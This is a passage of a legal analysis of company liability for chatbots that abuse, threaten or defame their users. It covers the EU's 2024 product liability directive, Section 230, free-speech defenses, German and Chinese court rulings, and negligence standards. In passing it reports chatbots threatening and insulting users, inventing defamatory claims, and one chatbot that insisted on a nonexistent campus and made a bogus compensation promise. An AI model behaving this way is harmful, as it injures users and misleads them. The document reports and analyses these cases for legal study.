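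The case against the physical-injury requirement is that it suits machines that act on bodies, while a chatbot acts almost entirely through words. The requirement therefore exempts companies from paying for the kind of harm their product is most likely to cause. Severe depression may keep someone out of work for months, when a broken wrist may keep them out for only days. Courts have traditionally been suspicious of claims for emotional harm partly because many rest on the plaintiff's memory of what happened, but a stored transcript shows exactly what the chatbot wrote and when.

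Dropping every limit would be a mistake, because the Cyberball experiments suggest that people can be mildly upset even when a computer doesn't throw them a ball. A better rule would require a diagnosed illness instead of bodily injury. This would exclude most trivial claims and probably wouldn't overwhelm the courts. If a chatbot answered 100 million questions a day and abused 100 users a day, and one in 500 of those users became ill as a result, there would be about 73 such cases a year. Both rates are guesses, and the true number could be many times higher, but the estimate would have to be far too low for there to be more cases than the courts could handle.

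A diagnosis requirement favors people who can afford to see a specialist. Clinicians would also often disagree about whether the chatbot caused the illness, but courts already resolve disagreements like that after car accidents. The European Union has now chosen a similar rule.

### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaced the EU's 1985 product liability law. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It also settles an old dispute by defining software, explicitly including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Because the directive covers products that companies supply commercially for free, a user who has never paid for a chatbot can sue.

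Damage covers death or personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under the preamble, psychological damage should be medically certified, affect the victim's general state of health and be such that it could require therapy or treatment. The preamble cites the World Health Organization's list of diseases as one guide.

A user with a diagnosed anxiety disorder could therefore claim without bodily injury if she could prove that a defective chatbot caused the disorder. The woman with the spreadsheet probably could not, unless her doctor had certified a recognized condition. Damage to reputation, privacy infringements and purely financial loss don't qualify by themselves, so the false statement about fraud would need a different claim. The directive leaves data protection rights intact, and a European user could rely on those for milder harm.

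A successful claimant can recover financial losses such as therapy bills and lost income. Compensation for suffering depends on national law. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Germany's bill allowed it under general civil law principles, and that the Dutch bill does not expressly mention medical recognition of psychological harm. A Dutch user might therefore argue that ordinary distress is enough, but a court would probably read the directive's requirement of medical recognition into the Dutch law, because the directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text.

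The definition of a defect resembles the American consumer-expectation test. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at what the public at large may expect, but they also consider the needs of the group a product is for, which would matter for a companion app aimed at lonely people. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, so a vendor can't assume that every user will stay calm and polite. A company can't make a defective product safe with warnings or escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", so the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would be a poor defense to a claim about a threat.

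Vendors have a better argument, which is that the directive does not count information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old law in 2021, when it held that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. A chatbot's vendor could argue that an insult on a screen is information in the same sense.

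The comparison with a newspaper is weaker than it looks, because a newspaper reproduces what a person wrote, while a chatbot composes its text by running software. Under the directive, software can cause damage "through its execution". According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm from that behavior. This seems to describe an abusive reply well, although the legislators may have been thinking mainly of physical danger. European judges will have to draw much the same line between design and content as Conway did.

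### How a European user could prove a defect

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be very hard for an individual suing an AI company, so the directive helps her get evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets, but secrecy alone doesn't protect a document from disclosure.

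A transcript of the threat and a medical certificate should be enough to make a claim plausible. The woman could then ask for the system prompt, the results of safety tests and other users' complaints about abuse. She might also want a count of the chatbot's abusive replies, which the company may not have made. According to the directive's preamble, evidence can include documents a company has to create by compiling what it already holds. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's bill expressly lets courts order such documents, while Finland's would let them order only how a company presents existing evidence. Companies should also be careful about what their in-house lawyers write, because many EU countries don't treat those communications as privileged, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

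If the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" during ordinary use caused the damage. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle. A threat in reply to a polite question about a spreadsheet is arguably just as obvious a malfunction. A company that has apologized for an anomaly, as Tencent did, would also find it awkward to claim that the chatbot was working normally. Many American courts allow a similar inference when a product fails in a way that normally only a defect would cause.

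Causation is harder to prove. A court must presume that the defect caused the damage if that kind of damage is typically consistent with the defect, judging mainly by similar cases, but there are hardly any similar cases of illness after abuse by a chatbot. The claimant may instead rely on a presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical or scientific reasons. She must still show that the defect was a likely cause of her illness, but she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. A clinician's evidence about when her symptoms began would probably matter more than any expert evidence about language models. If she had been depressed for years, the company would have an obvious alternative explanation.

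The company can rebut all these presumptions. It can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. Most vendors will struggle to prove this for abusive replies, which have been public knowledge since Bing's chatbot produced them in 2023. Arguing that the defect appeared after release usually won't help them, because that defense doesn't cover software still under their control. Their terms of use can't exclude liability to an injured user. A court may reduce the damages if the user was partly at fault, which might include provoking the chatbot.

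### When and where the new rules apply

EU countries have to put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market after that date, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this to after December 8, so products placed on the market on December 9 are also covered. As of December 5, therefore, nobody has been able to use the new rules.

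Chatbots already on the market generally stay under the old law, but a software update can count as a new product if it substantially modifies the original. Replacing the model behind an app might qualify, but a routine correction probably wouldn't. Which law applies could therefore depend on when the vendor introduced the model that produced the abuse.

In August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, by Reed Smith's count. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress. The Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, has since scheduled a vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reports that the bill passed. The German rules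 will cover apps and AI systems from December 9, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

Austria will be late in implementing the directive. Its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until Austria passes a law, a user whom a chatbot has made ill generally can't enforce the directive against a private company there, whereas a German user in the same position could sue the manufacturer. Austrian judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, and the user may be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

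## Does platform immunity or freedom of speech protect the company?

In the United States, a user who proves every part of a claim may still lose if the company can rely on Section 230, which gives online services immunity for information that other people provide, or on the First Amendment, which limits what speech courts can punish. Both were written long before chatbots could compose their own sentences.

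### Three conditions for immunity

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when a typical dispute was over a message a customer had posted on an online bulletin board. Its main sentence, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider".

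Platform immunity protects a company only if the company runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and someone else provided that information.

A chatbot on a company's servers easily meets the first condition, because the definition covers almost any system that gives many users access to a server. It also mentions software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which sounds like a chatbot summarizing web pages. But this wording only helps identify which businesses can have immunity, and doesn't turn what they produce into somebody else's information.

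Claims over defamation, threats and insults usually meet the second condition too, since the harm comes from the words, but a claim over a broken promise may not. *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, discusses the earlier case *Calise v. Meta*, in which a federal appeals court let plaintiffs sue over an alleged promise to act against fraudulent ads. A companion app that promised its characters would never be cruel might face a similar claim, although courts rarely find binding promises in a company's terms of service.

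Most of the argument about chatbots concerns the third condition. The statute defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because of the words "in part", a company can lose the immunity even if a user or a website also contributed.

When the immunity applies, it blocks state-law claims that are inconsistent with it, which include almost every tort claim. It doesn't affect federal criminal prosecutions. A separate clause protects services that block material in good faith because they consider it harassing, so a vendor takes little legal risk by filtering out its chatbot's abuse.

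### Who provided the chatbot's words?

Unlike an insult posted on X, a chatbot's insult to its user was not written by another person. The company trained or chose the model, runs it and often gives it instructions, so it is hard to argue that the company is not even partly responsible for what the model writes.

The legislators who wrote Section 230, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, have both said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, quotes Cox's view that when ChatGPT creates content later challenged as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during oral argument in 2023, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. None of these remarks binds a court, and what legislators say 27 years after a vote is weak evidence of what the text means, but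 here the text supports their reading.

Volokh argues, in a passage Brown also quotes, that immunity for a chatbot's false accusations would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". The target of a defamatory post can at least try to sue the person who posted it. One response would be to treat the chatbot itself as the other provider, on the theory that its developer can't predict each reply. But the statute requires a provider to be a person or entity, and a program with no legal existence is not obviously either and couldn't pay damages.

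One of the two main arguments for immunity is that a model learned everything from other people's writing, so its output only remixes their information. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail whenever a plaintiff can prove that the false claim did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. The article also cites Volokh's observation that human writers rearrange words they have encountered too. A novelist is still the author of her novel even though she learned English from other people's books.

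The company's better argument is based on the user's prompt. In a discussion of advertising tools, the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out that generated content depends on what the user enters, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. This has some force when a user asks for a threatening letter, because the user supplies the unlawful purpose. Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, doesn't think Section 230 covers chatbot output, but told Brown that it is hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them.

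The argument that the user's prompt produced the reply does not help the company against a polite user. Federal courts in the western states ask who materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In the invented case, the woman asked about a spreadsheet formula. The chatbot would not have replied without her question, but the question contributed nothing to the threat.

### A quotation, a summary and an insult

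The result should depend on where the harmful part of an output came from, as three variations on the invented case show.

In the first case, a local newspaper has wrongly reported that the woman was convicted of fraud, and the chatbot quotes the sentence accurately and links to the article. The newspaper provided the information, so the immunity should protect the chatbot's company as it would a search engine that shows the same sentence, and the woman can still sue the newspaper. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, that immunity often survives when AI only extracts quotes and snippets. The same reasoning would protect an app that displays, unchanged, an insulting greeting that another user typed for a character.

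A vendor could still lose the immunity if its chatbot adds to the quotation. If the chatbot introduces it with "Yes, she is a criminal", the quoted source did not write those words. The vendor may also be unable to show that someone else wrote the quoted sentence if the model reproduced it from its training data rather than from a search.

Now suppose the newspaper correctly reported that she was a witness at someone else's fraud trial, but the chatbot's summary says she was the defendant and was convicted. Immunity should fail because the chatbot added the conviction, which is the only defamatory part. Wolf River and Keene both describe this kind of error.

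A faithful paraphrase of a false newspaper article is a harder case, because the model generated the wording but the falsehood came from the newspaper. The vendor has a good argument for immunity if the test is who contributed what makes the statement unlawful, but not if any new wording counts as the vendor's own. The first test seems better, because Congress wanted to make the original source responsible, and here that source is the newspaper.

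An unprompted insult is the easiest case to decide. No website supplied it, the user did not ask for it, and there is no other author to sue. If she had asked the chatbot to mock her, she would have contributed to the mockery, but the company would have a stronger argument that she consented to it than that she wrote it.

### Rulings on AI features

No American court appears to have ruled on whether platform immunity covers a chatbot's reply to its own user. The closest decisions come from federal trial judges in Northern California and concern other uses of AI.

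In *Ryan v. X* (2024), a user sued over the suspension of his seven accounts, arguing that X lost its immunity because it used AI to moderate content. Judge William Orrick disagreed, reasoning that the content on the accounts was Ryan's, whether X, its AI system or both had decided to suspend them. The ruling protects a company that uses AI to moderate other people's posts, so it offers little help to a company whose AI writes the content itself.

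*Forrest v. Meta* (2024) concerned Facebook ads that falsely used the name and image of Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, to promote investment scams. He alleged that Meta's software mixed and matched parts of the ads and used generative AI to make them more effective. *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Judge Casey Pitts found a factual dispute over whether Meta's tools were neutral ones that scammers misused or had contributed to what made the ads illegal. Goldman thinks the judge was too generous to Forrest, whose complaint did not clearly explain what Meta had added.

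*Bouck v. Meta* (2026) went further. The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing Facebook ads in which well-known business figures seemed to offer investment tips. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's tool for generating ad text and images. A Reuters journalist's test of the tool persuaded Judge Richard Seeborg, according to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) on Tushnet's blog. The journalist asked for an ad about making 10% a week, and the tool added lines that were not in the request, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written this without inspiration from its user, but he held that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

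On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a companion case about a similar fraud. Those plaintiffs had alleged only that Meta's algorithms spread the ads, not that its AI helped to write them. The *Bouck* plaintiffs did allege that AI had composed part of the text, and the different result suggests that this allegation mattered. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 doesn't cover new material a model produces, as opposed to material it repeats verbatim.

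If that is right, an abused user has a stronger case than the *Bouck* plaintiffs, because the woman with the spreadsheet, unlike the scammers, didn't ask for anything dishonest. But Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that Seeborg had to accept the allegations as true, and that his decision doesn't bind other courts.

Seeborg also made a remark that could matter when a claim depends on what a company knew. Meta said it did not know the ads were fraudulent because software had reviewed them. He replied that choosing to use that software did not let Meta "claim it had no idea what was going on." By this reasoning, a vendor might be treated as knowing about a threat that its filter scored as probably abusive but let through. Tushnet objects in a blog post that this penalizes a company for having automated review instead of none. The objection is good when the filter gave the reply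 a low score, but much weaker when the filter flagged the reply and the company had configured it to show flagged replies anyway.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June 2026. Their case by then rested on false statements by Meta that led people to buy shares, so Seeborg held that a federal securities statute barred their state-law claims. That statute has nothing to do with insults, but any plaintiff who defeats immunity must still prove the claim. For the woman with the spreadsheet, the requirement of severe distress or bodily injury is probably a bigger obstacle than Section 230.

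### Appeals and lost evidence

Appeals courts have reached different results on whether Section 230 protects platforms whose algorithms recommend other people's content. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), one court held in 2019 that it protected Facebook when its algorithms suggested posts by Hamas to users. Another held in 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, that the immunity did not cover an algorithm that recommended a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" to a child. If recommending someone else's video can fall outside the immunity, writing a new sentence, as a chatbot does, is even more likely to.

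Appeals courts may now take longer to give guidance on chatbots. In August 2026, Judge Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, wrote for a panel that dismissed Meta's appeals because a company can't immediately appeal a ruling that denies it immunity. The decision covers the federal courts of the western states, where many AI companies are based. A company there that loses on Section 230 will generally have to settle or continue with the case until it can appeal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the ruling misguided and warns that small services as well as large ones will find it harder to end lawsuits early.

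A company that wants to rely on the immunity also has to keep the evidence that supports it. In *Forrest*, Meta had not preserved data on how its tools changed the ads. In August 2026 Pitts called this gross negligence and ruled that the court will assume, where data is missing, that Meta's tools applied every change they had created for an ad. An AI vendor that deletes its prompts and search results could face a similar assumption about where a false claim came from.

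### Why companies have not relied on Section 230

Character Technologies did not claim the immunity in the Garcia case, and Google did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit. Pete Furlong, a researcher who worked on the case against Character Technologies, told Nolan that by not claiming it, the company had in a way recognized that the defense was probably not valid. Given that role, his reading of the company's motives is not neutral, but it is plausible.

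Companies may also have a tactical reason to avoid these defenses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that a company has little reason to risk a ruling that could destroy both immunity and free-speech protection when it can win on other grounds. OpenAI won the Walters case without needing either. As long as the immunity remains untested for chatbots, companies can use the uncertainty in settlement talks.

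Congress could end the uncertainty. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it, Nolan reports. Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. That bill has apparently not become law either.

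Brown opposes a blanket exclusion, because responsibility can depend on the user's request and the developer's safeguards, and because small companies might withdraw useful products. A blanket exclusion would change little for unprompted insults, which the immunity probably doesn't cover anyway. It would mainly affect accurate quotations from other people's pages, where the case for immunity is strongest. A narrower bill could exclude only statements the system itself composed.

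### The Munich judgment

German courts have addressed more directly whose words an AI system produces. On May 28, 2026, Munich Regional Court I ruled for two publishing companies that Google's AI Overviews had linked to subscription scams. When a search combined a publisher's name with the German word for a scam, one Overview began its answer with "yes." *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google argued it had not adopted the content as its own.

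According to PPC Land's account of the written judgment, the court rejected this argument for three reasons. First, the Overviews presented the results in their own words and structure, with an opening "Yes", headings and advice on what to do. Second, they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The source they listed first, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers. Third, the publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the claims, so nobody would be fully answerable if Google only had to remove obvious violations after a complaint. The third reason is close to Volokh's argument about Section 230.

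According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the classification matters in German law because courts there have treated ordinary search engines as indirectly responsible for the pages they link to, and therefore liable only after someone has notified them of a manifest violation. The Munich court treated Google as directly responsible, because Google introduced the system and controls its algorithms. Google could also have compared each Overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The judges did not decide whether a company must check before it receives a complaint, since the publishers had already complained to Google by letter, email and its online form.

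The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay 80% of the court costs. It awarded no damages. Google said that an update had already removed the texts, but the judges found that the claims could still reappear. The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a supposed link to a debt collection agency, which the court did not think damaging enough to make Google prove it was true. The other concerned a sentence that was in neither Overview. The order is preliminary, and Google said in June that it would appeal.

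The court's reasoning about opinions could matter for insults. German constitutional law protects even unfounded opinions, and the court classed the statement about dubious business practices as an opinion. The statement lost that protection mainly because it rested on invented facts, but the judges also gave it less weight because it was "the result of an algorithm" and not a person's conviction. The same is true when a chatbot calls its user worthless, so by this reasoning German courts should protect such an insult less than the same words from a person. That would help someone in Reddy's position, as would the ruling that a company must answer for a system it controls. However, the case was about public search results, and a court might treat a private chat differently.

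Other German courts have reached similar conclusions on different legal grounds. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an order against xAI over Grok's false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. Vetrugno cites the order as an application of personality rights to something a chatbot made up. He also cites a Frankfurt court that accepted in principle that Google could be liable for an Overview under competition law. According to PPC Land, the plaintiff in that case lost because the Overview was not false. In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm found a comparable duty under unfair-competition law. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may therefore address the issue before any American appeals court does.

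### Are insults protected speech?

If Section 230 doesn't protect an American vendor, freedom of speech still might. The First Amendment restricts the government, but it also limits private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for speech is using state power against that speech.

The Supreme Court's leading decision on cruel words is *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011). Members of a small church had picketed near the funeral of a Marine killed in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". A jury awarded his father millions of dollars for claims that included intentional infliction of emotional distress. The Court ruled eight to one that the verdict could not stand, because the signs mostly concerned public issues and the protesters had stood peacefully on public land. It reasoned that if juries could award damages for such speech whenever they found it outrageous, they could punish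 opinions they disliked.

*Snyder* doesn't settle whether the First Amendment protects an insult in a private chat. The Court stressed the public nature of the subject and said that speech on purely private matters gets less protection. Gemini's message told one student that he was worthless, which is not a matter of public debate. Still, insults are not one of the few categories of speech that the Constitution leaves unprotected. The exception for "fighting words" covers face-to-face abuse likely to provoke immediate violence, and a chatbot's user is not face to face with anyone.

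The First Amendment does not protect true threats. Courts have already built free speech protections into the fault requirements for defamation, so a vendor that has lost on those requirements could not normally raise the First Amendment as a separate defense to the same claim.

### What the Garcia judge declined to decide

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech. In the Garcia case, Character Technologies argued that it does and that the First Amendment barred the claims. The company compared its characters to video game characters and to people on social media, and courts have protected speech in both settings.

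Judge Conway was not persuaded by the comparison. Courthouse News quotes her as writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. She declined to decide the question in the company's favor at an early stage, and the case settled before she returned to it. Courthouse News therefore overstates the decision when it summarizes it as a ruling that language models are not speech. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) adds that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

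Free-speech advocates criticized the decision. FIRE, an organization that litigates free-speech cases, asked for an immediate appeal. It argued that assembling words to convey information "is the essence of speech" and that the Constitution protects speech whatever tool produces it. FIRE warned that if output were not speech, the government could control what people learn from chatbots without any constitutional limit. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also called Conway's answer unfortunate.

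FIRE is right about the danger. A law forbidding chatbots to criticize the president should be unconstitutional, and it would be alarming if courts upheld it on the ground that a program wrote the criticism. But protecting people against such a law doesn't require treating everything a chatbot says as if a person had said it.

### Listeners without a speaker

Courts could use the right to receive information to protect chatbot output without deciding who, if anyone, is speaking. A person who asks a chatbot about abortion or socialism has an interest in the answer even if no human intended to say it. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025) includes this right among Character Technologies' arguments.

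The listener's right to receive speech is a poor defense when the listener is the plaintiff. The woman with the spreadsheet doesn't want to receive the threat, and Reddy did not want to receive Gemini's message. A vendor would have to appeal to other users' interests instead. It could argue that if it must pay damages for insults, it will train its models to be bland, and novelists will no longer be able to use them to write villains. That is a serious argument against a broad rule, but it has little force against a rule limited to serious, unrequested abuse of the user, which few people want to receive.

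The opposing argument is that the First Amendment protects people who have something to express, and that a randomly produced insult expresses nothing. No one at Google wanted to tell a student that he was a burden on society. The company called the message non-sensical, which could make it harder to defend later as protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own standards to posts. But Crowell & Moring notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether this still holds when an AI system does more than carry out a human editorial choice.

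People at the developer make many choices about a chatbot's tone and content, so some of its output arguably does have a human speaker. If a developer trains a model to be skeptical of conspiracy theories, its skeptical replies plausibly carry out an editorial policy, while an outburst that contradicts the developer's policy does not. Protection could therefore vary from one output to another, even in the same conversation.

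### The Florida State University shooting suit

A current case may produce a ruling on some of these questions. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, is suing OpenAI in federal court for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked for a suit over the shooting to be dismissed, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. In October 2026 the widow's side told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court seems not to have ruled on this by early December.

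Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously reveal murderous intent. If so, OpenAI is in a similar position to the publisher of a reference book that a criminal has read, and American courts have been very reluctant to hold such publishers liable. Joshi tries to avoid that comparison by emphasizing conduct.

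A win for OpenAI would not necessarily protect a company whose chatbot abuses its user. ChatGPT answered the gunman's questions, and other people might have had innocent reasons to want the same answers, whereas the woman with the spreadsheet received a threat instead of an answer. A ruling that ChatGPT's output is not speech would help her much more, because it would remove the constitutional defense regardless of what the chatbot said.

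### Can a company use both defenses?

A company claiming immunity under Section 230 has to argue that someone else provided the chatbot's output, but to claim free speech protection, it may have to argue that the output is its own expression. These positions are in tension, but American procedure lets a defendant argue both in the alternative.

When a platform is sued over other people's posts, both immunity and free speech can succeed as defenses. Section 230 can apply because a post is its author's information, and the First Amendment can apply because the decision to display or remove it can be the platform's own expression. Judge Orrick remarked in *Ryan* that the claims barred by Section 230 would probably fail under the First Amendment too. But the court in *Anderson* reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations are its own expression, they are not somebody else's information, which is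 all that Section 230 covers.

A chatbot's reply has no separate author whose words the company merely selected. In a second alert, Crowell & Moring warns that companies could lose both platform immunity and free speech protection for AI features that generate new material. The firm describes a theory that constitutional protection grows as immunity weakens, so a company always has one defense or the other, and a ruling that casts doubt on this theory. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law on addictive social media feeds. He compared a personalized feed to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", and concluded that it was not the platforms' speech. The case is on appeal.

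A company could lose both defenses without contradiction, because the tests differ. Section 230 immunity depends on who is responsible for creating the information, while the First Amendment protects expression and people's access to it. A court could find that the company is responsible for creating a chatbot's sentence and also that the sentence expresses nobody's view.

Losing Section 230 immunity would matter even if the company kept its First Amendment defense. Brannon and Holmes (2024) conclude in *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, that the First Amendment probably protects less than that immunity does. A First Amendment defense also tends to depend more on the facts, such as whether the person discussed was a public figure and what the company knew, so it is less likely to end a case at the start.

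A vendor's most consistent position is that the output is not the company's own assertion, but that users have a right to receive it. This position gives up Section 230 immunity and is nearly useless against the user who is suing. An operator that instructs its chatbot to mock people has a better claim to be expressing something, since a human chose the attitude. But the system prompt that shows the company had a message would also show that it meant to be cruel, which is otherwise the hardest thing to prove in a suit for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

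## What must a company do to take reasonable care?

In most suits an abused user could bring, a judge or jury would have to decide whether the company had been careful enough. This question is central to negligence claims and also arises in claims over defective design and in defamation claims by private people. No court seems to have ruled on what care a company must take to stop its chatbot from abusing a user. The closest guides are ordinary negligence law, a Chinese judgment about an invented university campus, and several recent statutes on companion chatbots.

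### Duty and breach

A judge first decides whether the company owed the user a duty of care. In the United States, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm normally owe one. Judges recognize a duty less readily when the only harm is distress. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), California's Supreme Court set out an influential list of considerations, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and how much of a burden the duty would be.

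The woman with the spreadsheet has a good argument that the harm was foreseeable, because chatbots have been abusing users in public since 2023. Her relationship with the operator also helps her. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn strangers about a gunman, but the woman is the operator's own user and the threat came from the operator's own chatbot. The relationship is even closer if a company sells a chatbot as a friend or therapist. The burden on the company depends on how widely a court defines the duty. A company can manage to prevent serious threats and sustained abuse but not every rude remark, so a judge who recognized a duty would probably keep it narrow.

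The next step is to decide whether the company breached the duty. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution would prevent only some accidents, B is compared with the losses it would prevent. Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, but it indicates that the important evidence is how often the chatbot abuses people, how badly it hurts them, and how burdensome it would be to stop it.

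Hand ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a company can be negligent even if it follows the common practice of its industry. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios, but Hand held the owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. OpenAI won the Walters case partly because nobody contradicted its expert's testimony that it led the industry in reducing errors. Under *Hooper*, a claimant could concede that point and still argue that the whole industry is careless about abuse.

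Statutes can also set the standard. In many states, breaking a safety law is enough to establish carelessness if legislators meant the law to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. Obeying the law is useful evidence of care but usually not conclusive.

### The invented campus in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes in eastern China, has given the most detailed judicial account so far of what a chatbot company owes its users. The case concerned a false answer rather than abuse (Song and Wu, 2026, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*).

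A man surnamed Liang registered with a general-purpose chatbot in March 2025. On June 29 he asked it about applying to a university, and it described a campus that doesn't exist. He corrected and scolded it, but it repeated that the campus was real and promised him 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if it was wrong. After he gave it admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot said it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

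The court held that the promise bound nobody. An AI system is not a legal person in China, so it can't make a promise or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to convey its own intentions, and nothing in ordinary business practice gave Liang reason to rely on a randomly generated offer. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's threat would not be the company's threat, and the user would have to show that the company was careless in allowing it.

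Liang also argued that the false information had misled him. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove fault. It gave four reasons. A general chatbot has no specific purpose to check its quality against, and its answers are not normally highly dangerous. The company has limited ability to predict or control each answer, and liability without fault might hold back the industry.

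The first and third reasons are less convincing for abuse than for accuracy. Nobody can check every answer about every university, but an inspector could easily test whether a chatbot threatens people who ask for help with spreadsheets. The company can screen for threats in general without predicting a particular one.

The judges then said the company must strictly review output for content the law forbids. It must also tell users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning when something important is at stake, and use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, adds that the court expects more from services such as counseling and emotional companionship.

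The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents before the model answers. The court found no fault by the company. Liang also had no evidence of any loss, and the court did not accept that the error had influenced his application. It dismissed his claim, and neither side appealed.

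Reports disagree about when the court dismissed the case. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG says January 2026, while Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, published that month, says December 2025. The December date is better supported, because CTILS cites a court notice of December 29, 2025, announcing that the judgment had already taken effect. Parties in China normally have 15 days to appeal, so the judges probably ruled by the middle of December. National newspapers covered the case in January, which may explain the confusion. The judgment was not public when CTILS wrote about it in February.

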